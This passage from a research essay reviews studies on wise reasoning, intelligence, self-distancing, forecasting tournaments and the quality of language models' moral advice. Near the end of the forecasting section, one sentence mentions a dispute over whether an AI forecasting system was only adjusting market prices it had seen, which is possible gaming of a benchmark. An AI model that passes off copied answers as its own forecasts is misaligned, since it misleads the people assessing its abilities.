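In a second experiment, run in the three weeks before the 2008 presidential election, 54 strongly liberal or conservative students predicted what would happen if the candidate they opposed won. Of these, 29 were told to answer as Americans living in the United States and 25 as Icelanders living in Iceland. The students answering as Icelanders scored higher on both aspects of wise reasoning, and this time the instruction accounted for 18% to 19% of the variance. Eight of them then signed up for a bipartisan discussion group, compared with three of the other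 students. If the instruction had no effect, a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

These effects look very large next to that of intelligence, which accounts for only about 0.2% of the variance in Grossmann's performance measure of wise reasoning. But the comparison is loose, because the size of an experimental effect depends on how different the experimenters make the conditions. Small samples also tend to exaggerate the effects that get published.

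### Solomon's paradox

People traveled far to seek King Solomon's judgment, yet he managed his own life badly. *Exploring Solomon's Paradox* (Grossmann and Kross, 2014) uses his name for the tendency to reason more wisely about other people's problems than about one's own.

In the first experiment, students in romantic relationships imagined that either their own partner or their best friend's partner had been unfaithful. They then rated, for example, how important it was to search for a compromise and how much they had considered other people's perspectives. They also described how the relationship might develop, and judges counted the different outcomes. Students who thought about the friend scored more than one standard deviation higher.

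People know less about a friend's relationship than about their own, so one could object that they are simply being accurate when they say they need more information about the friend's. The next two experiments address this objection by also comparing people who all considered their own problem. Some thought about it using "I" and "me", while others used their own name and "he" or "she". The third experiment replaced infidelity with a betrayal of trust by a friend or relative.

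| Participants | Variance explained by whose problem it was | Variance explained by distancing from one's own problem |
|---|---|---|
| 104 students | 25% | Not tested |
| 120 students | 12% | 6% |
| 469 adults | 5% | 1.5% |

Distancing helped both times and removed most of the gap between reasoning about oneself and reasoning about others. But the effects were much smaller in the largest and most varied sample. The scenario and some of the questions were also different for that sample, so the sample itself may not be the only reason.

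The 469 adults were either 20 to 40 or 60 to 80 years old, and the two age groups reasoned equally wisely about their own problems and about those of people close to them. The older Americans in Michigan did better than younger ones when reasoning about strangers. Decades of experience may improve people's judgment mainly when they have no personal stake in a problem. A change of pronoun helps when the problem affects them personally.

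### Training with a diary

A student who reasons more wisely for a few minutes in a laboratory may not do so in later conflicts at home. In *Training for Wisdom*, Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues (2021) tested whether practice carries over to new conflicts. They ran two experiments in which people kept diaries, and measured the same people before and after.

In the first experiment, 149 students and local residents in Ontario wrote every day for four weeks about that day's most important social event. The training group wrote in the third person, so that someone named Chris would write "Chris thinks" and "Chris feels". The control group wrote in the first person. A week before and a week after the diary period, everyone described a recent conflict or irritating encounter and their thoughts about it, with no instruction about pronouns. Two raters scored these texts on a five-point scale for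 each of five aspects of wise reasoning.

The training group improved by about 0.13 points on average and the control group by 0.02. The difference between these changes was statistically reliable but small, equivalent to a correlation of 0.084. Humility, perspective-taking and the search for a resolution improved, while recognition of change and the search for compromise did not.

The two groups did not differ reliably after the training, which weakens this result. The training group had started slightly lower by chance, and such groups tend to score closer to the average when retested, which may explain some of its improvement.

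The second experiment is more convincing. 406 American and Canadian participants kept a diary for a week, including a third group that received no instruction about pronouns. Scores rose by 0.31 points in the training group, 0.16 in the first-person group and 0.13 in the group without instructions. After the week, the training group scored higher than both other groups, but each difference was equivalent to a correlation of only 0.08. About half of the improvement thus came without distancing, perhaps because keeping a diary makes people reflect, or because they were answering the same questions a second time.

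Grossmann and colleagues also gave the Ontario participants a version of Raven's matrices before and after the diary period. The effect of training remained when they controlled for these scores, so a general improvement in cognitive ability is unlikely to explain the gain in wise reasoning.

### The same person on different days

If an instruction can change how wisely people reason, ordinary circumstances presumably can too. Grossmann, Gerlach and Denissen (2016), in *Wise reasoning in the face of everyday life challenges*, asked people to reflect on a bad experience from the day before. Jarrett (2016), in *Wisdom is more of a state than a trait*, reports that 152 people in Germany did this for nine days, and that a typical person's wisdom varied more between situations than average wisdom varied between people. Participants reasoned more wisely about situations where other people had been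 present than about those they had faced alone.

A person may take a single wisdom test on a bad day, which is a further reason to distrust the test's correlation with IQ. Correcting for this makes little difference, however. In the Ontario experiment, people's scores before and after the diary period correlated at 0.48. If a single session has a reliability of 0.48 and an intelligence test has a reliability of 0.85, the average correlation between intelligence and Grossmann's performance measure rises only from 0.046 to 0.046/√(0.48 × 0.85), or about 0.07.

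Averaging a person's scores over several days gives a more reliable measure than a single day's score. Suppose half of the variance in daily scores comes from lasting differences between people. One day's score then has a reliability of 0.50, but the average of nine days has a reliability of (9 × 0.5)/(1 + 8 × 0.5), or 0.90. So even if everyone is foolish on some days, some people are wiser than others on the whole.

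*Wisdom Reconsidered* (Smith, Dorfman and colleagues, 2025) followed 499 North American adults for a year. Several times that year, participants described an adverse experience and rated their own humility, recognition of uncertainty and change, perspective-taking and search for compromise. The researchers compared two models of how these four features are related. In a common-factor model, the features are correlated because one underlying trait produces them all, as some psychologists believe g does for scores on cognitive tests. In a network model, the features are distinct and affect one another directly. For instance, someone who realizes that he doesn't know a colleague's motives may, as a result, try to imagine the colleague's point of view.

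The network model fit the data better. The features were also less stable over time than personality traits or well-being. If wise reasoning is a network of habits, it may not be a single capacity, and each habit could depend on general intelligence to a different degree. This conclusion is tentative because the participants rated themselves.

Participants who reported more self-distancing or more distress than usual also reported more of these features three months later. This fits the diary experiments, but nobody assigned them to distance themselves, so something else in the participants' lives could explain the pattern.

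### Intelligence and one's own side

Self-distancing presumably helps because people reason differently when they have a stake in the answer. Myside bias in judging evidence is a related problem, and one might expect intelligence to reduce it.

In 2007, Keith Stanovich and Richard West tested whether students with greater cognitive ability were less biased. They asked 1,484 university students to judge factual claims that touched on their own lives, such as whether secondhand smoke harms people's health. Smokers and nonsmokers tend to disagree about this, and the size of the disagreement measures bias. Across eight such comparisons, Stanovich and West found very little evidence that the more able students were less biased. They had not told the students to set their own interests aside, so the result concerns what people do unprompted. The students also varied little in ability.

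In an experiment reported in 2017, the legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues showed some of their roughly 1,100 American participants, all adults, the results of a fictitious skin cream trial. Among patients who used the cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Among those who did not, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream can seem to work because 223 is the largest number, but only 75% of its users improved, compared with 84% of the others. People with high numeracy (skill with numbers) were more likely to work this out.

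Other participants saw the same kind of table about crime in cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. Here numeracy helped mainly when the correct answer suited the participant's politics, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed more than the least numerate ones did. Kahan and his colleagues called this pattern motivated numeracy. They proposed that numerate people look harder and find the mistake when they dislike the apparent answer, but accept it when they like it.

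Later replications have not reliably reproduced this extra polarization. In 2023 Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand reported no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large probability sample of Americans. It is therefore doubtful that cleverness makes partisans *more* biased. The weaker claim that cleverness does little to make them less biased fits both the failed replication and the results of Stanovich and West. This evidence bears on separability across individuals, because the studies compare people of differing ability without changing anyone's ability.

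### Is it the ability that changes, or its use?

A defender of the by-product view can accept all of these results. Suppose a bored student takes an IQ test, then does better on a second one after someone offers her money for correct answers. She has used more of the intelligence she already had rather than become more intelligent. Similarly, an instruction to think like an outsider may lead people to use an ability for wise reasoning that their general intelligence gave them.

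Solomon's paradox supports this reading. Students who reason well about a friend's unfaithful partner evidently have the ability to reason well about infidelity, but they fail to use it when the partner is their own. The distanced students are also unlikely to have learned a new skill from one minute of instruction. The experiments therefore establish that an intervention can separate the use of wise reasoning from intelligence, but they do not establish this for the underlying ability.

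How much this concession matters depends on what one means by wisdom. We judge people's wisdom largely by what they do in their own marriages and careers, where nobody reminds them to take an outsider's view. Most people would not call someone wise who has this ability but habitually leaves it unused. And if intelligence produced the habit as well as the ability, bright people should show less myside bias without being prompted, which Stanovich and West did not find. The experiments are therefore good evidence against the by-product view if wisdom includes how people ordinarily think, but weak evidence if it includes only what they can do at their best.

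In a further experiment, researchers could give the same distancing instruction to people across the whole range of intelligence. If the instruction helped only people with high intelligence scores, wise reasoning would depend on intelligence even though an instruction can change it.

It is also unclear whether the reasoning became wiser or only sounded wiser. The scoring rules for the diary experiments give an answer credit for mentioning a theme and more credit for developing it in depth. Someone who had learned to write "I may not know the whole story" would gain a point for humility even if she then ignored everything she did not know. Longer answers did not explain the effect in Ontario, which remained after Grossmann and colleagues controlled for word count. In the second experiment, however, the third-person style carried over into the final texts and could have let raters identify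 the participants who had been trained.

It is also unclear how long the gains last, because the final test came only one week after the diary period in the first experiment and one day after it in the second. Grossmann and Brienza wrote in 2018 that the effect of distancing is "not large" but appears reliable. Grossmann co-authored all the self-distancing and diary studies described here, so results from independent laboratories would considerably strengthen that judgment.

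The evidence that wiser reasoning improves people's lives is at most suggestive. In a follow-up survey one month after the Ontario training, participants reported feeling more positive toward people close to them with whom they had been in conflict. In the German diary study, people felt better and forgave more when they had reasoned more wisely about an event, but this may be because less hurtful events are easier to reason about wisely.

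Brienza, Kung and colleagues (2018), in *Wisdom, bias, and balance*, studied choices as well as feelings. Participants imagined fishing in shared waters and chose between a sustainable catch and trawling, which would benefit them at the others' expense. Those who had rated their reasoning about a personal conflict as wiser were somewhat more likely to cooperate (correlation 0.17). They were also more likely to say that they had tried to solve the conflict together with the other person (0.24) and less likely to say that they had retaliated (−0.13). No money depended on the fishing game, and participants reported their own behavior in the conflict.

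People can feel better and cooperate more without understanding their situation correctly. The unemployed graduates predicted their own careers, and the partisan students predicted four years of American politics. Kross and Grossmann scored how humbly they made these predictions but did not score their accuracy.

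## Thinking style and intelligence in forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, people estimate the probability of future events, and the organizers score the estimates against what happens. No rater decides whether an answer sounds wise, so humble or eloquent wording doesn't affect the score. If good judgment came entirely from general intelligence, intelligence tests should predict who forecasts accurately, and thinking style should not improve that prediction once researchers account for intelligence.

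Forecasting research gives mixed evidence on whether wisdom is separable from general intelligence. Among the highly educated volunteers in the best-known tournament, intelligence modestly predicted forecasting accuracy, and self-reported open-mindedness weakly predicted it. In broader samples, cognitive tests predict forecasting accuracy much better than they predict scores on wisdom tests.

### Scoring a forecast

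The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which meteorologists also use. In its single-outcome form, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If the event occurs, a forecaster who gave it a probability of 0.8 scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, and one who gave it 0.6 scores 0.16. If it does not occur, the first forecaster scores 0.64 and the second scores 0.36.

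The score gives people a reason to report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event is 70% likely. If she says 0.7, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21, where lower is better. If she exaggerates and says 1, it rises to 0.30, and if she hedges and says 0.5, it rises to 0.25. Over many questions, a good score therefore requires both knowledge of the world and an accurate sense of the limits of that knowledge.

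But accuracy is only part of wisdom. Forecasters don't have to judge which goals are worth pursuing, so Mark, who took a widow's savings, could forecast as well as Vera. Tournament questions must also have clear answers soon, which excludes most questions about how to live. Forecasters usually have no personal stake in the outcome, whereas Solomon's paradox concerns people who do. So tournaments test judgment about facts under fairly favorable conditions.

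### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, launched a forecasting tournament for five university-based teams. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, did best two years in a row. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) examined 743 of the project's volunteers, who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. The questions included whether Bashar al-Assad would remain president of Syria through January 2012 and whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by April 2012.

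The volunteers had an average Brier score of 0.30. Mellers and colleagues add up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so their scores run from 0 to 2, and a yes-or-no forecast gets twice the score it would get if only one outcome were counted. Someone who gave all outcomes equal probability on every question would have scored 0.53.

Luck alone did not explain why some forecasters did better than others. After the first 25 questions closed, Mellers and colleagues identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters. The best stayed ahead for the rest of the two years, by about half a standard deviation on average. People chose which questions to answer and could have chosen easy ones, so Mellers and colleagues compared each forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question.

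Before each season, the volunteers took tests of ability, knowledge and thinking style. The table shows each predictor's correlation with accuracy, with the signs reversed so that a positive number means better forecasts.

| Predictor | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Number of forecasts per question (updating) | 0.49 |
| Time spent on a question before forecasting | 0.30 |
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
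| Raven's matrices (fluid intelligence) | 0.23 |
| Political knowledge, two tests | 0.18 and 0.20 |
| Training in probabilistic reasoning | 0.17 |
| Cognitive reflection, short and extended tests | 0.15 and 0.14 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |
| Numeracy | 0.09 |

Cognitive reflection tests consist of problems like the bat-and-ball question. Actively open-minded thinking means seeking out evidence against one's own view and weighing it fairly. Two other measures of thinking style did not reliably predict forecasting accuracy. One measured how much people dislike leaving a question unsettled, and the other measured whether they explain events by one big idea or many small ones.

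In a regression by Mellers and colleagues, people one standard deviation higher in intelligence were 0.18 standard deviations more accurate than others with the same training, team status, political knowledge and open-mindedness. The corresponding figure for political knowledge was 0.15, and open-mindedness made no reliable difference. In a more elaborate model that also included updating and time spent, open-mindedness had a small effect of 0.07, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.13.

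Intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness together explained about 10% of the variance in forecasting accuracy. Updating forecasts and time spent on them explained about 29%, and all the predictors together explained 41%. Mellers and colleagues note that such figures would be lower in a new sample.

### Noisy questionnaires and select volunteers

Random measurement error does not explain why open-mindedness predicted accuracy less well than Raven's matrices did. Short tests contain a lot of random error, which could hide a real effect of thinking style, and the open-mindedness questionnaire had only seven items and a reliability of 0.65. Accuracy had a reliability of 0.88, so correcting for error in both measures raises their correlation from 0.10 to 0.10/√(0.65 × 0.88), or 0.13. The same correction raises the correlation between Raven's matrices and accuracy from 0.23 to 0.29.

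The numeracy test had three questions, at least 86% of the volunteers got each one right, and its reliability was only 0.11. Its low correlation with forecasting accuracy, 0.09, therefore does not mean that numeracy is unimportant for forecasting. Correcting for the test's low reliability would raise the correlation to 0.29, as high as the figure for Raven's matrices, but a correction that large is too large to be reliable.

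A reliable questionnaire might still miss the thinking style it is meant to measure. According to *Actively Open-Minded Thinking Beliefs (AOT)*, a guide to the scale, it measures whether people believe that actively open-minded thinking is good. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* gives the example statement "Beliefs should always be revised in response to new information or evidence." Someone can sincerely agree with this and still ignore an article that contradicts their views.

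The volunteers were also an unusual group. All had at least a bachelor's degree and had completed about two hours of tests before they could enter. They scored about as well as MIT students on the short cognitive reflection test. Their average open-mindedness score was 5.91 out of 7, which left little room to score far above average. This narrow range probably lowered the correlations for both intelligence and style. Mellers and colleagues also limited their analysis to people who stayed for both years and made at least 30 forecasts, which excluded those who lost interest.

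Intelligence does not explain most of the small correlation between open-mindedness and forecasting accuracy, because open-mindedness and intelligence were only weakly related in this group. Holding Raven's scores constant lowers the correlation from 0.10 to 0.08, and holding the extended cognitive reflection test constant instead lowers it to 0.07. Thinking style, as the questionnaire measures it, therefore explains some variance in accuracy that intelligence does not, but less than 1%.

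### Why updating predicts accuracy so well

The high correlation for updating partly reflects how the tournament was scored. A person who first forecast Assad's survival in November could revise the forecast in late January, when there was much less time left for him to fall. Mellers and colleagues averaged each person's scores across all their forecasts on a question, so people who returned to it often got credit for later, easier forecasts.

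When Mellers and colleagues analyzed only people's first forecasts, the effect of updating disappeared, while the other effects remained strong. With the other predictors equal, frequent updaters therefore made no better first forecasts than other people, and their advantage came from returning to the question later.

Returning to a question is part of good judgment. A doctor who makes an average first diagnosis but reconsiders it when the test results arrive will serve her patients better than one who never looks again. Intelligence barely predicted this habit, which is relevant to whether wisdom is separable from intelligence. The number of forecasts per question correlated with Raven's scores at only 0.17, and with the open-mindedness questionnaire at 0.05.

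The habit of revising forecasts could just reflect interest or free time. The project paid its volunteers a fixed sum if they forecast on at least 25 questions in a season, regardless of accuracy, so they had no financial reason to keep revising.

### Open-mindedness and gathering information

Laboratory studies show more clearly how open-mindedness might help. *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration* (Haran, Ritov and Mellers, 2013) reports three online studies that varied how much control people had over the information they received.

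In one study, Haran and colleagues showed 183 people a screen of scattered objects, such as 47 balls in four colors, for four seconds at a time. People could look as often as they liked before judging which kind was most common and giving a range for the total number. More open-minded people looked more often and judged more accurately. Cognitive reflection and enjoyment of hard thinking predicted neither the number of looks nor accuracy. Perseverance toward long-term goals did not predict accuracy either, and its weak link with the number of looks was no longer reliable after accounting for age. The number of looks accounted for all of the link between open-mindedness and choosing the most common kind, and part of the link between open-mindedness and accurate ranges.

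In the next study, Haran and colleagues did not let people choose how many times to see the objects, and instead randomly assigned 220 people to see them two, five or eight times. People who saw them five times chose correctly 72% of the time, compared with 61% for those who saw them twice, but open-mindedness no longer predicted accuracy. Haran and colleagues conclude that open-mindedness had helped by making people gather more information, not by helping them use it better. They also point out that nobody has a prior opinion about which balls are most common, so the study could not test for myside bias by checking whether open-minded people are fairer to evidence against their own side.

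A study with a more realistic task asked two hundred people to predict the winners of ten American football games from a past season. They could request up to ten facts about each game, such as the teams' records. Open-minded people asked for more facts. They predicted more accurately in the six games that the team with the better record won. They did slightly worse in the other four, although that difference could be due to chance. Their predictions followed the facts, which favored the losing team in those four games.

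Gathering facts can still be wise. Nobody can know in advance which games will be upsets, and someone who always picked the team with the better record would have got six games right, compared with an average of 5.65. But open-mindedness improves forecasts only as far as the available information is a good guide. Someone who sincerely wants the truth but reads mostly propaganda may end up further from it than someone who reads nothing.

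In the tournament, open-mindedness was almost unrelated to updating and to the time people spent on a question, with a correlation of 0.05 for each. One possible reason is that the tournament website recorded the time volunteers spent viewing a question but not the time they spent reading the news elsewhere.

### Training and teams

Mellers and her colleagues (2014) ran experiments within the tournament to test whether changing people's habits would improve their forecasts, which correlations cannot show. They randomly assigned volunteers to receive no training, training in imagining different scenarios, or training in probabilistic reasoning. The probabilistic training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates, and watch for errors such as wishful thinking. The researchers also assigned people to work alone, work alone while seeing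 the crowd's forecasts, or join a team of about 15 who shared articles and criticized one another's reasoning.

Probabilistic training and teamwork worked best, so the project kept only these in the second year. If about half the volunteers were in each condition, the correlations in the table imply that trained forecasters were about 0.35 standard deviations more accurate than untrained ones, and team members about 0.63 standard deviations more accurate than people working alone. Trained and untrained volunteers had nearly the same Raven's scores, as expected after random assignment.

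The training result is evidence that an intervention can improve judgment without raising fluid intelligence. The training may also have increased what volunteers could do, since some probably had not known the methods they were taught. In the self-distancing experiments, by contrast, the instruction may only have led people to use an ability they already had. A defender of the by-product view can reply that the methods taught in training are learned knowledge, which is part of crystallized intelligence.

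The effect of teams is weaker evidence about individual judgment, because a team member can use a colleague's research and copy a better forecast, so her score partly measures what her teammates know. Still, knowing when to rely on a colleague is what makes Daphne, the cardiologist, wise.

### The Forecasting Proficiency Test

Identifying good forecasters through a tournament takes months. Mark Himmelstein and his colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tried to do it in about an hour with *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, which combines cognitive tasks with real forecasting questions. They studied a broader pool of people than the Good Judgment Project did and found a much stronger relation between ability and accuracy.

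Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, used the same project's data. In their first study, 170 people recruited through Facebook took tests that gave 20 scores, then made 15 forecasts of quantities that change over time, such as economic figures. For each forecast, participants gave several estimates that marked out a range, rather than one probability, and they lost more points the further these estimates fell from the true value. An overall score on the tests correlated with accuracy at 0.71. In a second study, with 1,194 people and 36 questions, the correlation was 0.67, so the tests explained about 45% of the variance in accuracy. The intelligence factor in the Good Judgment Project had a correlation of only 0.22, which explains about 5% of the variance.

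The Good Judgment Project's use of select volunteers cannot explain the whole difference between the two correlations. For a narrower range of ability to shrink a correlation from 0.67 to 0.22, the volunteers would have to vary only a quarter as much as people in the broader sample. The volunteers' scores on a 12-item version of Raven's matrices had a standard deviation of 2.43, so the broader sample would need a standard deviation of almost 10, which is impossible on a test scored from 0 to 12.

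The tasks must therefore explain part of the gap. Some of the 20 scores came from tests that closely resemble forecasting, including one that involves extending a time series. Inattentive participants would also do badly on both the tests and the forecasts, which raises the correlation between them. Participants also made their forecasts in a survey, without months to follow the news and revise. In the Good Judgment Project, Raven's scores correlated with accuracy at 0.22 on the first 50 questions but only 0.10 on the last 50, which suggests that practice matters.

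The battery also measures more than general intelligence. In addition to Raven's matrices and vocabulary, it includes a test of denominator neglect, the tendency to think that 9 chances in 100 are better than 1 in 10 because 9 is the larger number. This test was among the most informative, and its scores alone correlated with accuracy at more than 0.5. Another test measured how well people revise a probability when they get new evidence. Himmelstein and his colleagues report that this skill and sensitivity to base rates (how common something is in general) predict accuracy even after they control for more traditional measures of intelligence.

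The full test explains 75% of the variance in accuracy, but it includes forecasting questions, so part of what it measures is forecasting skill itself. The newsletter *Telling the Future*, whose author took part in the Good Judgment Project, reports that the cognitive tasks alone explained about 40% in an earlier version of the test, which is close to Merkle and colleagues' figure.

Cognitive tests are better at identifying poor forecasters than outstanding ones. Merkle and colleagues found that most of their tests gave more information about people of below-average ability. This resembles the idea that wisdom requires some intelligence but that additional intelligence helps less and less. However, the tests may simply have been too easy to separate people at the top. The Good Judgment Project called its top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters". A third of those who took the Forecasting Proficiency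 Test scored below its 75th percentile.

### Intelligence and effort, or something more?

These results could mean that accurate forecasting depends mostly on intelligence and effort. Across a broad sample, cognitive tests explain nearly half of the variation in accuracy. Among able people, those who spend more time on their forecasts and revisit them do better. Open-mindedness adds almost nothing, and in the laboratory it helps because open-minded people gather more information, which is itself a kind of effort. If this interpretation is right, the part of wisdom that consists of accurate beliefs is close to a by-product of intelligence, at least among people willing to make the effort.

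The other reading is that "effort" includes a difference in thinking style. Two equally intelligent people may both spend an evening on a question, one looking for reasons she might be wrong and the other collecting support for his first guess. In the study with the scattered objects, open-mindedness was a better predictor than perseverance of who would keep looking, and enjoyment of hard thinking did not predict it. This result is hard to explain if effort is just energy or diligence.

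For self-reported style, the first reading fits the tournament results better, because an effect that explains less than 1% of the variance is too small to support a separate capacity. But general intelligence does not fully explain the results either, because people can learn to reason about probability, and the habit of revisiting a forecast is only weakly related to Raven's scores. AI systems now compete with superforecasters too, although *The copier line*, a forum post, describes a dispute over whether one model was only adjusting the market prices it had seen.

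A better test of thinking style would measure how people respond to evidence against their views. Mellers and colleagues counted how often forecasters revised their forecasts, but this count does not distinguish people who revise in response to opposing evidence from those who revise only when the evidence supports their views. Researchers could give forecasters of equal intelligence the same mix of supporting and opposing evidence, and check whether those who respond equally to both kinds later make more accurate forecasts.

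## Whether training on human text gives language models wisdom by default

Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which gives the by-product view an argument of its own for AI:

1. Human writing contains a great deal of wise advice and reflection.
2. To predict such writing well, a model has to learn how wise people reason.
3. Post-training gets the model to answer in this way rather than in the many other ways it has learned.
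4. Therefore, a capable language model is wise without any special effort.

In pretraining, the penalty for each word is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Suppose an advice columnist writes "Before you confront your brother, find out why". A model that has learned only grammar might give "why" a probability of 2%, for a penalty of 5.6 bits. One that has also learned how columnists think about family quarrels might give it 20%, for a penalty of 2.3 bits. Training therefore favors whatever helps a model predict what a thoughtful person would say.

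Models seem to absorb people's attitudes to thinking. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* reports that people prefer deliberation to intuition. When the researchers asked ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4 the same questions, the models' average ratings differed from people's by only 0.62 and 0.44 points on an 11-point scale. The researchers think this is probably because the preference is common in the training text. But a model can rate deliberation highly without deliberating well, just as a person can endorse open-mindedness on a questionnaire and still ignore contrary evidence.

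Learning how people judge particular cases is harder. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), GPT-4o and an older model predicted how people would rate 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The predictions correlated highly with the average ratings of 940 people, but differed clearly in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good acts as better, and bad acts as worse, than people did. Both models are now old, so this is weak evidence about current ones.

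Even if the argument succeeds, it supports only part of the by-product view, because the wisdom would come from the human text. An equally capable model trained only on mathematics and computer code might have very little wisdom. Wisdom and capability would then develop together because they come from the same training data, but a developer could separate them by changing the data.

### Three claims in one conclusion

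Calling a language model wise could mean that it can produce wise text, that it gives wise advice by default when asked, or that it acts wisely when making its own decisions. A novelist can do the first without the other two, by writing a wise character but giving friends rash advice and acting foolishly in his own marriage.

The first two steps of the argument support only the claim about what a model can produce. The training text also includes vindictive letters, get-rich-quick schemes and terrible advice, and a model that predicts text well has to predict these too. Whether it gives good advice by default depends on post-training, in which people choose what to reward. Post-training already takes effort, and if people reward good advice, they are training for something close to wisdom.

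Inferring wise action from good advice assumes that a model would do what it advises. Solomon's paradox, the finding that people reason better about a friend's problem than about their own, is a reason to doubt this assumption for people. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, has separate scenarios in which an AI system advises someone and in which it acts itself. Ratings of a system's advice are weak evidence of how it would act, and the conduct of deployed systems is better evidence.

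### How people rate models' advice

Early studies found that people liked chatbots' advice. In 2023, the University of Melbourne's *Move over, agony aunt* described an experiment with 50 dilemmas from ten advice columns. Each of 400 participants read one dilemma with two unlabeled answers, and about three-quarters preferred ChatGPT's answer to the columnist's. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) found that, without knowing the source, 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those of undergraduates, who were not a demanding comparison.

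*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of a stronger adviser than earlier research had used, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. Nine hundred people judged answers to 50 dilemmas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. They rated the model's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced.

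*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) addressed the possible objections that ordinary readers miss subtle mistakes and that GPT-4o had seen some of Appiah's columns in training. The study used 20 dilemmas that appeared after GPT-4's release. The participants were 100 members of the public, 69 MBA students and 18 experts, including academics, pastors and a rabbi. Some participants rated the usefulness of single answers without knowing the source. GPT-4's advice scored 0.11 points higher on a seven-point scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

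Other participants chose between the two answers:

| Group | Chose GPT-4's advice |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 59.6% |
| Experts | 55.5% |
| MBA students | 51.3% |
| All participants | 57% |

Only the results for the public and for the whole sample were statistically reliable. Just 11 experts made this comparison, so the true rate at which experts prefer GPT-4 could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 75%. The study therefore does not establish that experts prefer the model's advice, but it gives no sign that they consider it worse. Meincke and colleagues collected these ratings in 2023, and current models are far more capable than GPT-4.

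*When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on more ordinary problems. For 50 posts from a Reddit forum about self-discipline, the study compared answers by GPT-4o and GPT-5 with the most popular human comment and another highly rated one. The 161 raters said they worked in jobs that involve giving advice, such as teaching, counseling and human resources. Without knowing the sources, they ranked both models' answers above the best human comment, and the gap widened when they considered the likely benefit over several months.

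GPT-4o scored slightly higher than the newer GPT-5 on most items, and Kumar and colleagues conclude that progress on benchmarks does not necessarily improve advice. The evidence for this is thin, because raters ranked the two models about equally overall and GPT-4o's small lead on long-term benefit could be due to chance.

Tests with an answer key also favor the models, but they mostly measure whether a model can recognize a good response. PsyPost's *AI chatbots outperform humans in evaluating social situations, study finds* describes a test that asks participants to pick the best and worst of four actions in each of 12 social scenarios. The answer key came from 109 human experts, and chatbots scored higher than people. In *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (2026), nine families of models answered a questionnaire on five virtues and scored highest on practical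 wisdom, averaging 90.4 out of 100. Someone who can recognize a wise answer could do well on either test, even if they wouldn't speak or act wisely unprompted.

No published study seems to have given language models the Berlin interview or Grossmann's wise reasoning tasks and scored them by the usual criteria. Johnson and colleagues propose doing this with new and more detailed scenarios, because the models' training data probably includes discussion of the original ones. Unlike ratings of usefulness, such a study would allow a direct comparison with human scores.

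### Better advice or better prose?

Raters may prefer models' answers because of how they are written. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the model's high ratings to its style. *Large Language Models are Capable of Offering Cognitive Reappraisal, if Guided* (2024) compared how well models and an expert psychologist helped people see their troubles differently. The models' replies were longer and used more common, generic phrases. The researchers suggest the generic wording may partly explain why raters preferred them.

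An editing experiment by Kumar and colleagues suggests the same thing. They asked a language model to improve the top Reddit comments while preserving each comment's voice and core message. The average length rose from 113 words to 317, and a new group of 49 raters ranked the longer comments best overall, ahead of edited GPT-4o replies. Comments edited to follow suggestions from the first study's raters instead stayed at about 120 words and ranked last. Raters apparently reward length, or the thoroughness that comes with it. But the longer comments may also have contained better advice, and the edited GPT-4o replies ranked first for long-term benefit.

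Writing style does not fully explain GPT-4's performance against Appiah. Meincke and colleagues gave the model a sample of his writing so that its answers would resemble his, and it still did at least as well as he did. But readers' choices also depend on whether they know the source. In a further experiment with 642 people, 54% of choices favored the AI advice when the sources were hidden, compared with 47% when they were labeled.

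One remedy is to score tone separately. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) does this for requests in which the model has to infer some of the user's circumstances. It also scores whether the user could follow the advice, whether the reply acknowledges uncertainty, and whether the advice could cause harm. Suppose a model warmly encourages a domestic worker to confront her employer in a place where she would lose her home and her legal right to stay for doing so. The reply might sound kind, but it would score badly for feasibility and harm.

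### The case that models lack wise metacognition

Johnson and colleagues doubt that good answers are enough for wisdom. They divide wisdom into two kinds of strategies. *Object-level* strategies, such as the rule of thumb "prioritize family relationships", produce possible solutions to a problem. *Metacognitive* strategies manage the object-level ones by seeking the information they need, choosing between them when they conflict, and checking whether the result makes sense. In their example, a mother named Willa advises her quarreling children to put their relationship before money, but she would question that advice if one child were exploiting the other.

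The pretraining argument is strongest for object-level strategies, because human writing is full of them. Johnson and colleagues think models are weakest at metacognition. They grant that models have some rudimentary metacognition, such as the ability to sort mathematics problems by solution method. But they cite evidence that models often make up an answer instead of admitting ignorance, and have trouble judging their own goals, their abilities and the strength of their evidence.

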